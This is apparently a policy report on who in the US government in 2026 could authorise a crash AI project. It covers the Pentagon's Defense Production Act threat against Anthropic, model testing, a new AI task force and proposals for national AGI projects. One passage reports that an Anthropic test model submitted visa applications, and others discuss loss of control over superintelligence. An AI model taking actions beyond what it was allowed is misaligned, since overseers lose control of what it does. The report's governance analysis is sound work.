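One objection is that the vaccine programme could be public because a virus can't react to disclosures, whereas al-Qaeda's members might have changed how they communicated if they had known what the NSA could intercept. A government in an AI race would argue that its rival could also exploit what it disclosed.

The objection is partly right, especially for the autumn of 2001, when officials feared another attack within weeks, but it justifies less secrecy than the Bush administration imposed. Al-Qaeda would have learned nothing if Stellar Wind had been disclosed to Ashcroft's deputy or the other ten judges, who already handled similar secrets. The NSA's own lawyers also had the clearances, yet as late as 2003 the White House would not let them read the Justice Department's opinions on the programme.

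It is harder to say whether Congress could have passed a law without helping the enemy. Senator Tom Daschle reportedly said at the meeting of 10 March that this would be impossible "without it becoming very public". Yet Congress publicly passed such a law in 2008, in broader terms, and the intelligence agencies still wanted the power. They evidently thought they could keep their targets and methods secret while everyone knew the power existed, which had been the idea behind FISA since 1978.

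Warp Speed also had rivals. In July 2020 the British, American and Canadian governments accused Russian intelligence of trying to steal vaccine research. The companies guarded their manufacturing methods, while the government published the programme's existence, its goals and the standard for release. An AI project could probably separate what it keeps secret from what it publishes in a similar way. A rival could do a great deal with a copy of the model or the details of its training, but much less with the project's budget or the name of the official who must approve the next stage. Announcing the project might still provoke the rival into going faster, a risk the vaccine programme did not face. That might justify delaying a public announcement, but not hiding the project from the officials who must approve it.

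## The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act

On 24 February 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the AI company Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using its model, Claude. He warned that the government could otherwise compel the company to comply under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Officials had used the DPA during Operation Warp Speed to move vaccine contracts ahead of other orders, but never to make a company supply AI on terms it rejected. Hegseth dropped the threat within days and blacklisted Anthropic instead, so no court has decided whether he could have carried it out, or whether a president could use the act to force an AI company to work on a crash project.

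### What the act allows

The DPA had seven titles in 1950 and has three today, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize government contracts. Title III lets the president pay for more production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions, the expiry date and some smaller powers, such as collecting information from companies and arranging voluntary agreements among them. President Biden used Title VII to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Rozenshtein (2026) recalls in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Republicans called even this overreach.

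Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which contains powers of very different strength:

- The government can jump the queue by requiring a company to fill a defence order before anyone else's. From an AI company it would get the same service as other customers, only sooner. Officials do this routinely, including for software.
- It can compel a contract by requiring any company it considers capable to accept an order and carry it out.
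- It can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" among users, on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary for national defence. Officials rationed copper and aluminium during the Korean War in this way.

Officials have hardly used the power to allocate since then. Rozenshtein draws on James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge, who calls the power's broad wording the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

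The original act also had a Title II, which let the president requisition equipment and materials in exchange for compensation. In the steel case, Truman's lawyers rejected its procedure as too slow, and Congress let the power lapse in 1953. Today's act therefore lets the government tell a company what to supply, to whom and in what order, but doesn't expressly let it take the company's property.

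### From ultimatum to blacklist

The Defense Department began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but the contract the Pentagon signed still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, however, Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

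Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from an appeals court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, and Anthropic refused his terms on the 26th. On the 27th, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of contracts. According to Endrias and Rozenshtein's *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (2026), the only earlier reported use of the label was against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

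Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut the company off from Amazon and Google, which supply its computing. The formal decisions in March were narrower. They ordered the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in defence work.

The government had a serious argument against the two limits. The armed forces answer to elected leaders and the law, and a supplier does not normally choose which lawful missions its product may serve. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Endrias and Rozenshtein think the designation was unlawful, but accept that a supplier who can restrict uses mid-operation creates a single point of failure. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either restricted purpose, according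 to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On this account, the dispute was about who decides how the military may use Claude, and the government was not asking for a particular weapon.

Anthropic replied that its limits "have not affected a single government mission to date". It had never hidden those limits, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Anthropic also had good reason to want more than a promise of lawful use, since the government's own lawyers would usually decide what was lawful. In 2001 the executive branch treated warrantless surveillance as legal on the basis of one Justice Department lawyer's secret opinions. A later defense secretary might also have different intentions from Hegseth's.

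Critics noticed that within three days Hegseth had gone from treating Claude as indispensable to treating it as a danger. The change makes some sense, because an army that depends on a product has more reason to fear what its maker might do. But it is hard to see why an urgent danger could stay in military systems for six months. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's ban.

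### Two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. One law's process takes place entirely inside the Pentagon, without notice to the supplier. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the designation under that law on 26 March, and the government appealed, according to Anthropic's brief to the other court (Anthropic, 2026). In August, Lin ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

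The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic immediately, saying the matter was urgent. Challenges under this law go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

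On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the department considered within the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A buyer can't easily inspect an AI model for hidden changes, as it could most military supplies, but the fear is still about what the company might do. In its request for a rehearing on 13 October, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

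The Pentagon can keep Claude out for now. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither case settles what the DPA allows, but they show that judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same dispute, depending on the statute and on how much they trust a claim of urgency. A president who wanted to force a lab to work for the government would therefore presumably choose the statute carefully.

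### Three demands

How strong the government's case would be under the DPA depends on what it demanded.

The mildest demand, and the most likely one in February, was for the existing Claude without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and that its power to allocate services on any conditions covers such a demand. Anthropic could argue that the limits were part of the service and that it sold unrestricted Claude to nobody. The distinction matters because Baker doubts that the act can force a company to supply something it doesn't ordinarily make. He thinks Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly, although some government agencies read the act more broadly. The regulations also let companies refuse an order if the buyer won't meet their established terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override this. Rozenshtein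 thinks neither side had an easy case and that the wording on allocation arguably favours the government.

Forced retraining would be harder to justify because Anthropic trains some restrictions into the model itself, and a Claude without them would look much more like a new product. By default, companies may also refuse orders for "a service not performed". The government's best reply is that the DPA defines services to include developing critical technology.

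Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, though one judge refused to order Apple to do so. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position. But judges might apply the major questions doctrine, as three justices did in the tariff case, and retraining would raise a new free speech question. Courts have not settled whether choosing how a model behaves is an editorial decision. If it is, the government would be forcing Anthropic to express views it rejects.

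The third demand, for a laboratory's weights and enough computing capacity to develop them further, matters most for a crash project. Rozenshtein's article does not cover demands beyond retraining, so any claim about what the DPA would allow here is extrapolation.

Computing power seems like the easier part to get. Cloud companies already sell it, so the government could place large orders and require the companies to fill them first. Taking most of the supply would count as allocation, and the president might have to find that computing power was scarce, essential to defence and unobtainable in other ways without serious disruption to the market. A president who had already decided to start a crash project would probably make these findings easily.

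Companies like Anthropic sell access to their best models but guard the weights closely, so on Baker's reading an order for a copy of the weights would be for something they do not supply. The government could call the weights "materials" and allocate them to itself. But allocation has usually meant deciding who gets goods that a company is already selling, while taking a copy of its most valuable secret is closer to requisition. Congress let the requisition power lapse, and a court could reasonably conclude that Title I does not restore it.

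The government would also want the researchers. The DPA's priority power expressly excludes contracts of employment, so they could resign.

A company that received any of these orders would probably comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. A suspension might protect the company from contract terms, but it would come too late if the government had already copied the weights. Many companies would never go to court, since, as Baker observes, the mere availability of such a power can be enough to make them agree. By the time Hegseth made his threat, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

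### An expiry date that keeps moving

Most of the DPA's powers expire on a set date unless Congress renews them. Congress missed the deadline of 30 September 2025, and the powers lapsed. If Hegseth had made his threat that October, he would have had no Title I powers to use. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025) records that Congress put a renewal in the annual defence bill in December. The new deadline was 30 September 2026.

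The next extension lasted ten weeks, until 11 December 2026. It is one sentence in a stopgap spending law, between provisions on food aid and on fees for regulating toxic chemicals (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026)). The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The law took effect on 2 September, so the powers did not lapse again that autumn, but as of 5 December they had only six days left.

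This sunset clause limits the president more than the yearly renewal of a national emergency does, because the president can't extend the DPA alone. But a member of Congress who disliked how Hegseth had used it could not have voted against the extension without also voting against funding the government. Letting the DPA lapse is also a clumsy way to punish abuses, since it stops routine defence orders too.

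Meanwhile the administration kept using the act, and on 22 October Trump invoked it to increase petroleum production. EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Secretary of War to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that his memorandum relied on Title III, waived several of its requirements and set no spending total. Congress had provided $1 billion for the act in 2025 without saying in the statute what the money was for. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that recent grants included $42 million for a gas pipeline backed by a Republican congressman in a close race.

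A president could also use Title III to pay for data centres, and might have far more money to spend. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for the 2027 financial year. It published a breakdown that includes chemicals, minerals and missiles, which is more detail than Congress got under "Expediting Production" in 1944. Even so, Title III lets officials direct large sums on a finding that something is essential to defence.

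### A bill to require a declared emergency

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act until September 2031 and limit when the president can use Title I. The president can currently use it whenever doing so seems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The bill would also require a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

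If this had been law in February, Hegseth could not have relied on the January memorandum and a contract dispute alone. Trump would have needed a published emergency declaration, which Congress could have voted to end. But the limit is weaker than it sounds, because the president declares the emergency, and government lawyers might argue that one of the many emergency declarations already in force covered AI.

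The bill would also loosen the spending limits in Title III. At present, Congress must approve purchases and subsidies that total more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall, unless the president waives the rule. Under the bill, officials would only have to notify the relevant committees once the total passed $100 million. The bill would therefore make it somewhat harder for a president to coerce an AI company but easier to pay one.

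Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 7688, on 25 February, the day after the ultimatum. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on 4 March, and it went on the House calendar in April, according to wtfvote.us' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. As of August, it had no Senate counterpart. In July the House narrowly passed a defence bill that also renews the DPA through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The new conditions on Title I could become law if the final version of the defence bill includes them. Otherwise H.R. 7688 expires with this Congress in January.

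### Should a company be able to refuse?

Anthropic's refusal was a check because it was outside Hegseth's control and it delayed and exposed a decision. If Anthropic had agreed, the public would probably have heard little about what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do with AI, and no judge would have examined how the Pentagon treated a supplier that objected.

Nobody elected Anthropic, and its two limits reflect its own judgement of which military uses are acceptable. Many people who approve of these limits would object if another company refused to let the armed forces use its model to defend an ally. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful uses.

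This useful distinction supports Anthropic more than Thayer allows. The company offered limited terms, the Pentagon accepted them, and Anthropic declined when the Pentagon wanted different ones. The Pentagon was then free to end the contract and buy from a competitor. Thayer's concern would be much stronger if Anthropic had secretly changed Claude or cut off the military during an operation. A right to decline is easier to defend when the government has other suppliers. If one company had the only model capable of stopping an attack, it would come close to deciding national policy by refusing.

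But the same competition makes refusal a weak check. The day after the designation, OpenAI announced its own classified contract with the Pentagon. It claimed similar limits, though critics doubt that they go much beyond existing law. The Pentagon could find another laboratory, just as the Bush White House found another lawyer to sign when the Justice Department refused to. It could also punish the laboratory that refused, as a warning to others. If the September ruling stands, the next company will know that it may lose far more than one contract by refusing.

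Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI. This seems right, since Congress has a mandate that both Anthropic and a procurement official lack, and a company's refusal is easiest to justify when it gives Congress time to act. Anthropic's refusal gave Congress more than nine months, which it has used mostly to extend the DPA. If Anthropic had agreed in private, the public would not have had even that chance. A government planning a secret project would go first to the companies most likely to agree.

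## Who decides on frontier AI in the US government in 2026

No American statute seems to name the official who would decide to start a crash AI project. In 1949, a president considering a new weapon had to deal with a commission that Congress had created for the purpose. Today, the president would work through a research programme, a testing system, an agreement with the leading companies and a White House task force, all of which the executive branch has put together since November 2025. Only some of the documents behind these arrangements are public.

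### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy and other science agencies to adopt AI. Long (2025) reports in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* that officials held the first formal meeting on it that December with 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. Attendees included Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office.

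The Genesis Mission, set up by a public order, aims to speed up scientific research with AI. Despite the comparison, it is not a crash project to build AGI, but it would be a convenient place to put one. The Department of Energy runs the laboratories that descend from the wartime bomb project, has long experience of secret work and now deals regularly with the AI companies. A president could give the programme a larger task with another order, much as Roosevelt moved from uranium research to bomb production in stages.

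Officials could start a project with the department's existing funds and computers, but its scale would be limited because private companies own most of the world's AI computing power and an executive order can't appropriate money. To compete with the leading laboratories, officials would soon need help from either Congress or the companies.

### Testing models before their release

The government learns what new models can do partly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models so the center could assess them before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

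Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, in early June. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle how the government would review frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the result was a voluntary framework, which the government kept private, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy. Their complaint is understandable if their largest competitors discussed the rules with officials in a closed meeting.

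Critics object to the framework's secrecy and lack of a legal basis. In a 9 September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition urged Trump to release the framework, which gives the government priority access to models through a confidential process. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that Trump, without explicit authority from Congress, has created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", because his administration sets the standards for new models and decides who gets early access and when companies may release them.

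Later reporting supports part of this argument. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". It is hard to see how a purely voluntary system can reject anything. A company could in principle release its model anyway, but the companies have seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

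The legal objection is weaker than it sounds. A president needs a statute to require a licence but not to ask companies to cooperate, so a court might find nothing to strike down as long as the companies keep agreeing. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies' cooperation is voluntary or required without reading the framework.

Officials have good reasons to keep some of it secret. If they published their test questions, developers could train models to pass, and a rival might learn from a full account of the results which abilities are within reach. Neither reason justifies hiding which official decides, how long the decision may take or how to appeal. The Food and Drug Administration was harder to overrule in 2020 because it had published its standard for vaccines.

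An alarm is also most likely to start in this testing system. If a model showed a frightening new ability, the company and a few officials might know about it weeks before anyone else. They would then be the ones to tell the president there was an emergency.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies joined. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes four layers of controls on frontier models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord also leaves room for later legislation.

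The accord that Trump and major AI executives signed is voluntary and "morally binding," which means in practice that no court can enforce it (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

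Independent audits could still help, since a serious finding would put a board in an awkward position. But the accord covers how companies supervise themselves. These accounts mention no limit on what the government may ask of a company in an emergency, and they don't identify who in the government may ask.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. (He had just ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) names its four leaders:

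- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is in charge
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing.

The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its other members include the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Neither report names a member from the Energy Department, which runs the Genesis Mission, or from the Commerce Department, which tests the models. These departments may have a role that the announcement left out.

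The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's responsibilities (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the members asked the president's council of science advisers to study AI risk. The study will cover threats to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The third topic comes closest to the fear that AI is getting out of hand.

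*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account, reported by Bloomberg, that the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will lead a working group on the September accord. Michael will build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and the force's leaders warned all companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The force does not seem to have published any findings as of early December.

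The government badly needs an early warning system, because it would otherwise depend on what companies chose to tell it. But under this plan, Anthropic would report its failures to a senior official at the Pentagon, which has blacklisted the company and is still fighting it in court. A company in that position may be tempted to report as little as it can.

The chain of command also makes it hard for Congress to question the task force. A White House chief of staff does not need Senate confirmation and rarely testifies to Congress. Clayton answers to the congressional intelligence committees for his main job, but it is less clear whether they could make him explain advice he gave Trump as head of the task force.

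### An intelligence chief in charge of the response

By law, the director of national intelligence is the president's principal adviser on intelligence, so if a report arrived that a Chinese laboratory was about to pull ahead, Clayton would be responsible for telling Trump how much to trust it. As head of the task force, he would also coordinate the government's response.

There is a practical case for combining the two jobs. VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the best models and deal with a sudden encryption crisis. He thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. Clayton can see both the foreign intelligence and the companies' confidential reports, and having one person who already understood both would save time in a real emergency.

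Even so, the combination seems unwise for a decision as large as a crash project. An official running a response has a reason to keep judging the threat serious, since a milder assessment would suggest that the response was unnecessary. The intelligence officials who justified warrantless surveillance after 2001 repeated their warnings for every renewal, and none declined to sign. An official could also be biased toward understating a threat. Trump gave the force the task of making sure "that America continues to lead the World", as ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him. Its leader might therefore be slow to accept evidence that the most dangerous systems were American.

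The government handled this better in 1949. A private citizen chaired the panel that confirmed the first Soviet atomic test, and the panel was not responsible for choosing the American response. Both sides in the hydrogen bomb dispute could then argue from the same fact. Trump could do something similar by leaving the assessment with Clayton, assigning coordination to someone else, and letting a few cleared outside scientists examine the evidence. This might delay a decision to build by some days, which would do little harm, but an order to shut down a dangerous system might have to skip the outside review.

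### A pause that nobody ordered in public

The government's response to the encryption scare is the best recent example of how it directs AI companies in secret. In private discussions that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that they had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

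In early December the *New York Times* reported the request to OpenAI and Anthropic. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) relays a later Reuters report that Google had received it too. Reuters' two anonymous sources said all three companies had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei thought it unclear whether all of them had complied.

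The companies have not directly confirmed any of this. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of 5 December does not announce a pause. It says that the companies had consulted the government closely about "what to disclose and when", restricted access to their findings and strengthened the safeguards on their models. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Since the companies had reportedly stopped their own research, this may be a polite objection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating. According to Geo News, he told a podcast that the government was right to claim authority over who may see such work.

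The NSA is considering firmer rules, according to Geo News. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see important findings first, and companies would have to limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether the government intended these as formal requirements, how it would impose them, or which agency would enforce them. Such rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

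The request was probably defensible when the NSA made it. It was narrow, the companies could resume work at any time, and every hostile intelligence service might have learned where to look from a public debate in the summer. But it had drawbacks that nobody outside could assess. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Some foreign cryptographers could find their own work classified and be barred from seeing it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, says, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the same research.

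As far as anyone has reported, the NSA cited no statute, set no end date and published nothing. The companies apparently agreed, so none had a reason to sue. Truman, by contrast, seized the steel mills with a published order, so the owners could immediately challenge it in court.

In this case the government asked companies to slow down, but it could use the same private channel to ask for more work on a military problem, early use of an unreleased model or a share of a company's computers. A crash project might begin as a series of such reasonable requests, without any one of them being an obvious decision to start. Roosevelt's approval of the bomb is hard to date for much the same reason.

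### Proposals for a legal power to stop

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the government to support an international effort on tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

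Amodei then outlined legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier laboratories would have to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block training it judged too risky. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

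The administration has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that the big companies want rules that would protect them from competition. The worry is reasonable because a rich company can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a new one. But it applies at least as strongly to the present framework, which officials discussed with the largest companies in private. A statute would let smaller companies read the rules and object to them.

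Amodei's proposals are about private laboratories, but for a crash project it matters more whether they would bind the government. An agency that could stop companies from training dangerous models but had no power over a Pentagon or Department of Energy project would be unable to regulate the developer most likely to be working in secret. A president could even use the agency's power to hold back private competitors while a state project caught up. The power to block training would be a real check only if it covered the government's own models and the project's leaders could not dismiss the official who held it.

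Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that in June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, and that OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law the same week. Until Congress passes such a law, officials can keep relying on private agreements with AI companies, and members of Congress will have trouble finding out what those agreements contain.

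### Where the decision would probably fall

Suppose a laboratory privately tells the government that its unreleased model can do most AI research by itself, and the NSA believes a Chinese laboratory is close behind. Clayton would probably combine the two reports and take them to Wiles and Trump, perhaps after talking to the other leaders of the task force. Trump could decide that week to start a project, with fewer than a dozen people in the room. The Pentagon or the Department of Energy would carry it out, at first with existing money and willing companies.

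The intelligence committees in Congress might learn of a crash AI project early if an intelligence agency ran it, because the law requires the executive branch to keep them informed of intelligence activities. If the Department of Energy ran it as research, the members of Congress who handle the department's budget might hear first. The president's lawyers would have to approve any use of emergency powers, but a project that companies had joined willingly might not need those powers.

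The table shows who could legally make each of the five decisions in early December 2026, days before most of the DPA's powers were due to expire.

| Decision | Who could take it | Under what authority | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring the emergency | The president, mainly on the advice of the director of national intelligence | The National Emergencies Act, if the president wants to use emergency statutes; an informal judgement needs no authority | Congress and the public, if the president makes a formal declaration; otherwise only those the president tells |
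| Starting and paying | The president, through the energy or defense secretary; Congress for very large sums | Existing appropriations, the Genesis Mission order and DPA subsidies | The contractors and probably some members of the budget committees, perhaps only in closed session |
| Taking over laboratories or computing | The president, or officials acting for the president | The DPA, which is fairly strong for computing and doubtful for model weights; a company's consent needs no statute | The company, which could sue if it objected; if it agreed, perhaps nobody else |
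| Using or releasing the result | The company for its own model, after government testing; the president for a state model | The unpublished testing framework for companies; no specific statute for a state model | The testing agencies before release and the public afterwards; for secret use, perhaps a few members of Congress |
| Stopping | The company for its own work, or the NSA by asking it; the president for a state project; Congress by refusing money | Private control, informal requests, presidential command and the power over spending | The project's staff; nobody has a clear duty to tell the public, or to report that the original reason has gone |

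## Proposals for a national or international AGI project

A president could currently start a crash AI project within a week, with only a few advisers involved. Several people have proposed more deliberate arrangements. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to start a race to AGI in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that the government would take charge whether or not anyone had planned for it. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, and Hastings-Woodhouse worked out how an American project might operate. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave the work to companies with shareholders around the world. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI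 should look like* (2026) would give it to a group of allied countries.

| Proposal | Who would authorize it | Who would run it | Who could stop it | Emergency assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Congress | The executive branch, through contracts with companies | Nobody named; Congress could cut the money | A race with China |
| Situational Awareness | The executive branch, with money from Congress | The leading laboratories, merged under government control | The officials in command | Chinese spying and a race to superintelligence |
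| Harris and Harris | The government, with money from Congress and investors | Companies, probably under the Department of Energy | Overseers yet to be chosen | Chinese theft and sabotage, and loss of control |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | The president or Congress; Congress for the oversight board | The government | Any technical worker for a short time, the president, and the board | A race, and loss of control |
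| Bostrom | Investors, under ordinary company law | One or more companies | The host government | None, though AGI may be near |
| Forethought | Governments, by treaty | Companies under contract | The founding governments | A sudden change in political mood as AGI approaches |

### Two calls for speed

The commission's twelve members approved their report unanimously and put the AGI programme first among their ten main recommendations. They wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad contracting powers for several years, with money for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, so suppliers would have to fill orders for it first.

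A public vote in Congress would be a great improvement on how the atomic bomb was funded. But Congress would decide at the start, when it knew least, and then hand over its powers for years. The recommendation doesn't require a safety test or a check on whether China is still racing.

Aschenbrenner presents his main claim as a forecast that a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories, would bring the government in by 2027 or 2028. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would approve trillions of dollars. He thinks Congress should know more about the project than it knew about the Manhattan Project in the 1940s, and suggests Senate confirmation for key officials. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out what the other checks would be.

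Aschenbrenner's best argument is that a company's chief executive should not control superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) if it turns out to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments, while the laboratories' own governance schemes "collapsed the first time they were tested". This is a fair point about companies, but courts and voters can restrain a government only if they know what it is doing, and his researchers would work in a secure facility under constant monitoring.

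*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts as of May 2026, found that most of his technical forecasts were holding up but most of his political ones were not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Some of his deadlines are still a year or two away, so he could still be right.

### A chain of command modelled on nuclear weapons

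Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than a hundred specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence officers and constitutional lawyers. They worry that a secret project, which has to keep its inner circle small, would leave a few people in control of a superintelligence. Nuclear command is their model for combining speed, secrecy and democratic control. A commander could make some narrow decisions on the spot but would have to refer others to someone more democratically accountable. Several people would have to approve each major decision independently. The project would use codes and keys, and would regularly test whether anyone in the chain of command was under foreign pressure.

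The authors acknowledge that the comparison with nuclear launch is inexact. A nuclear crew can choose little more than where to aim and whether to launch, but a person can give an AI almost any instruction, so the project would also need a way to check the instructions. The authors do not specify how many people must sign or which decisions count as major.

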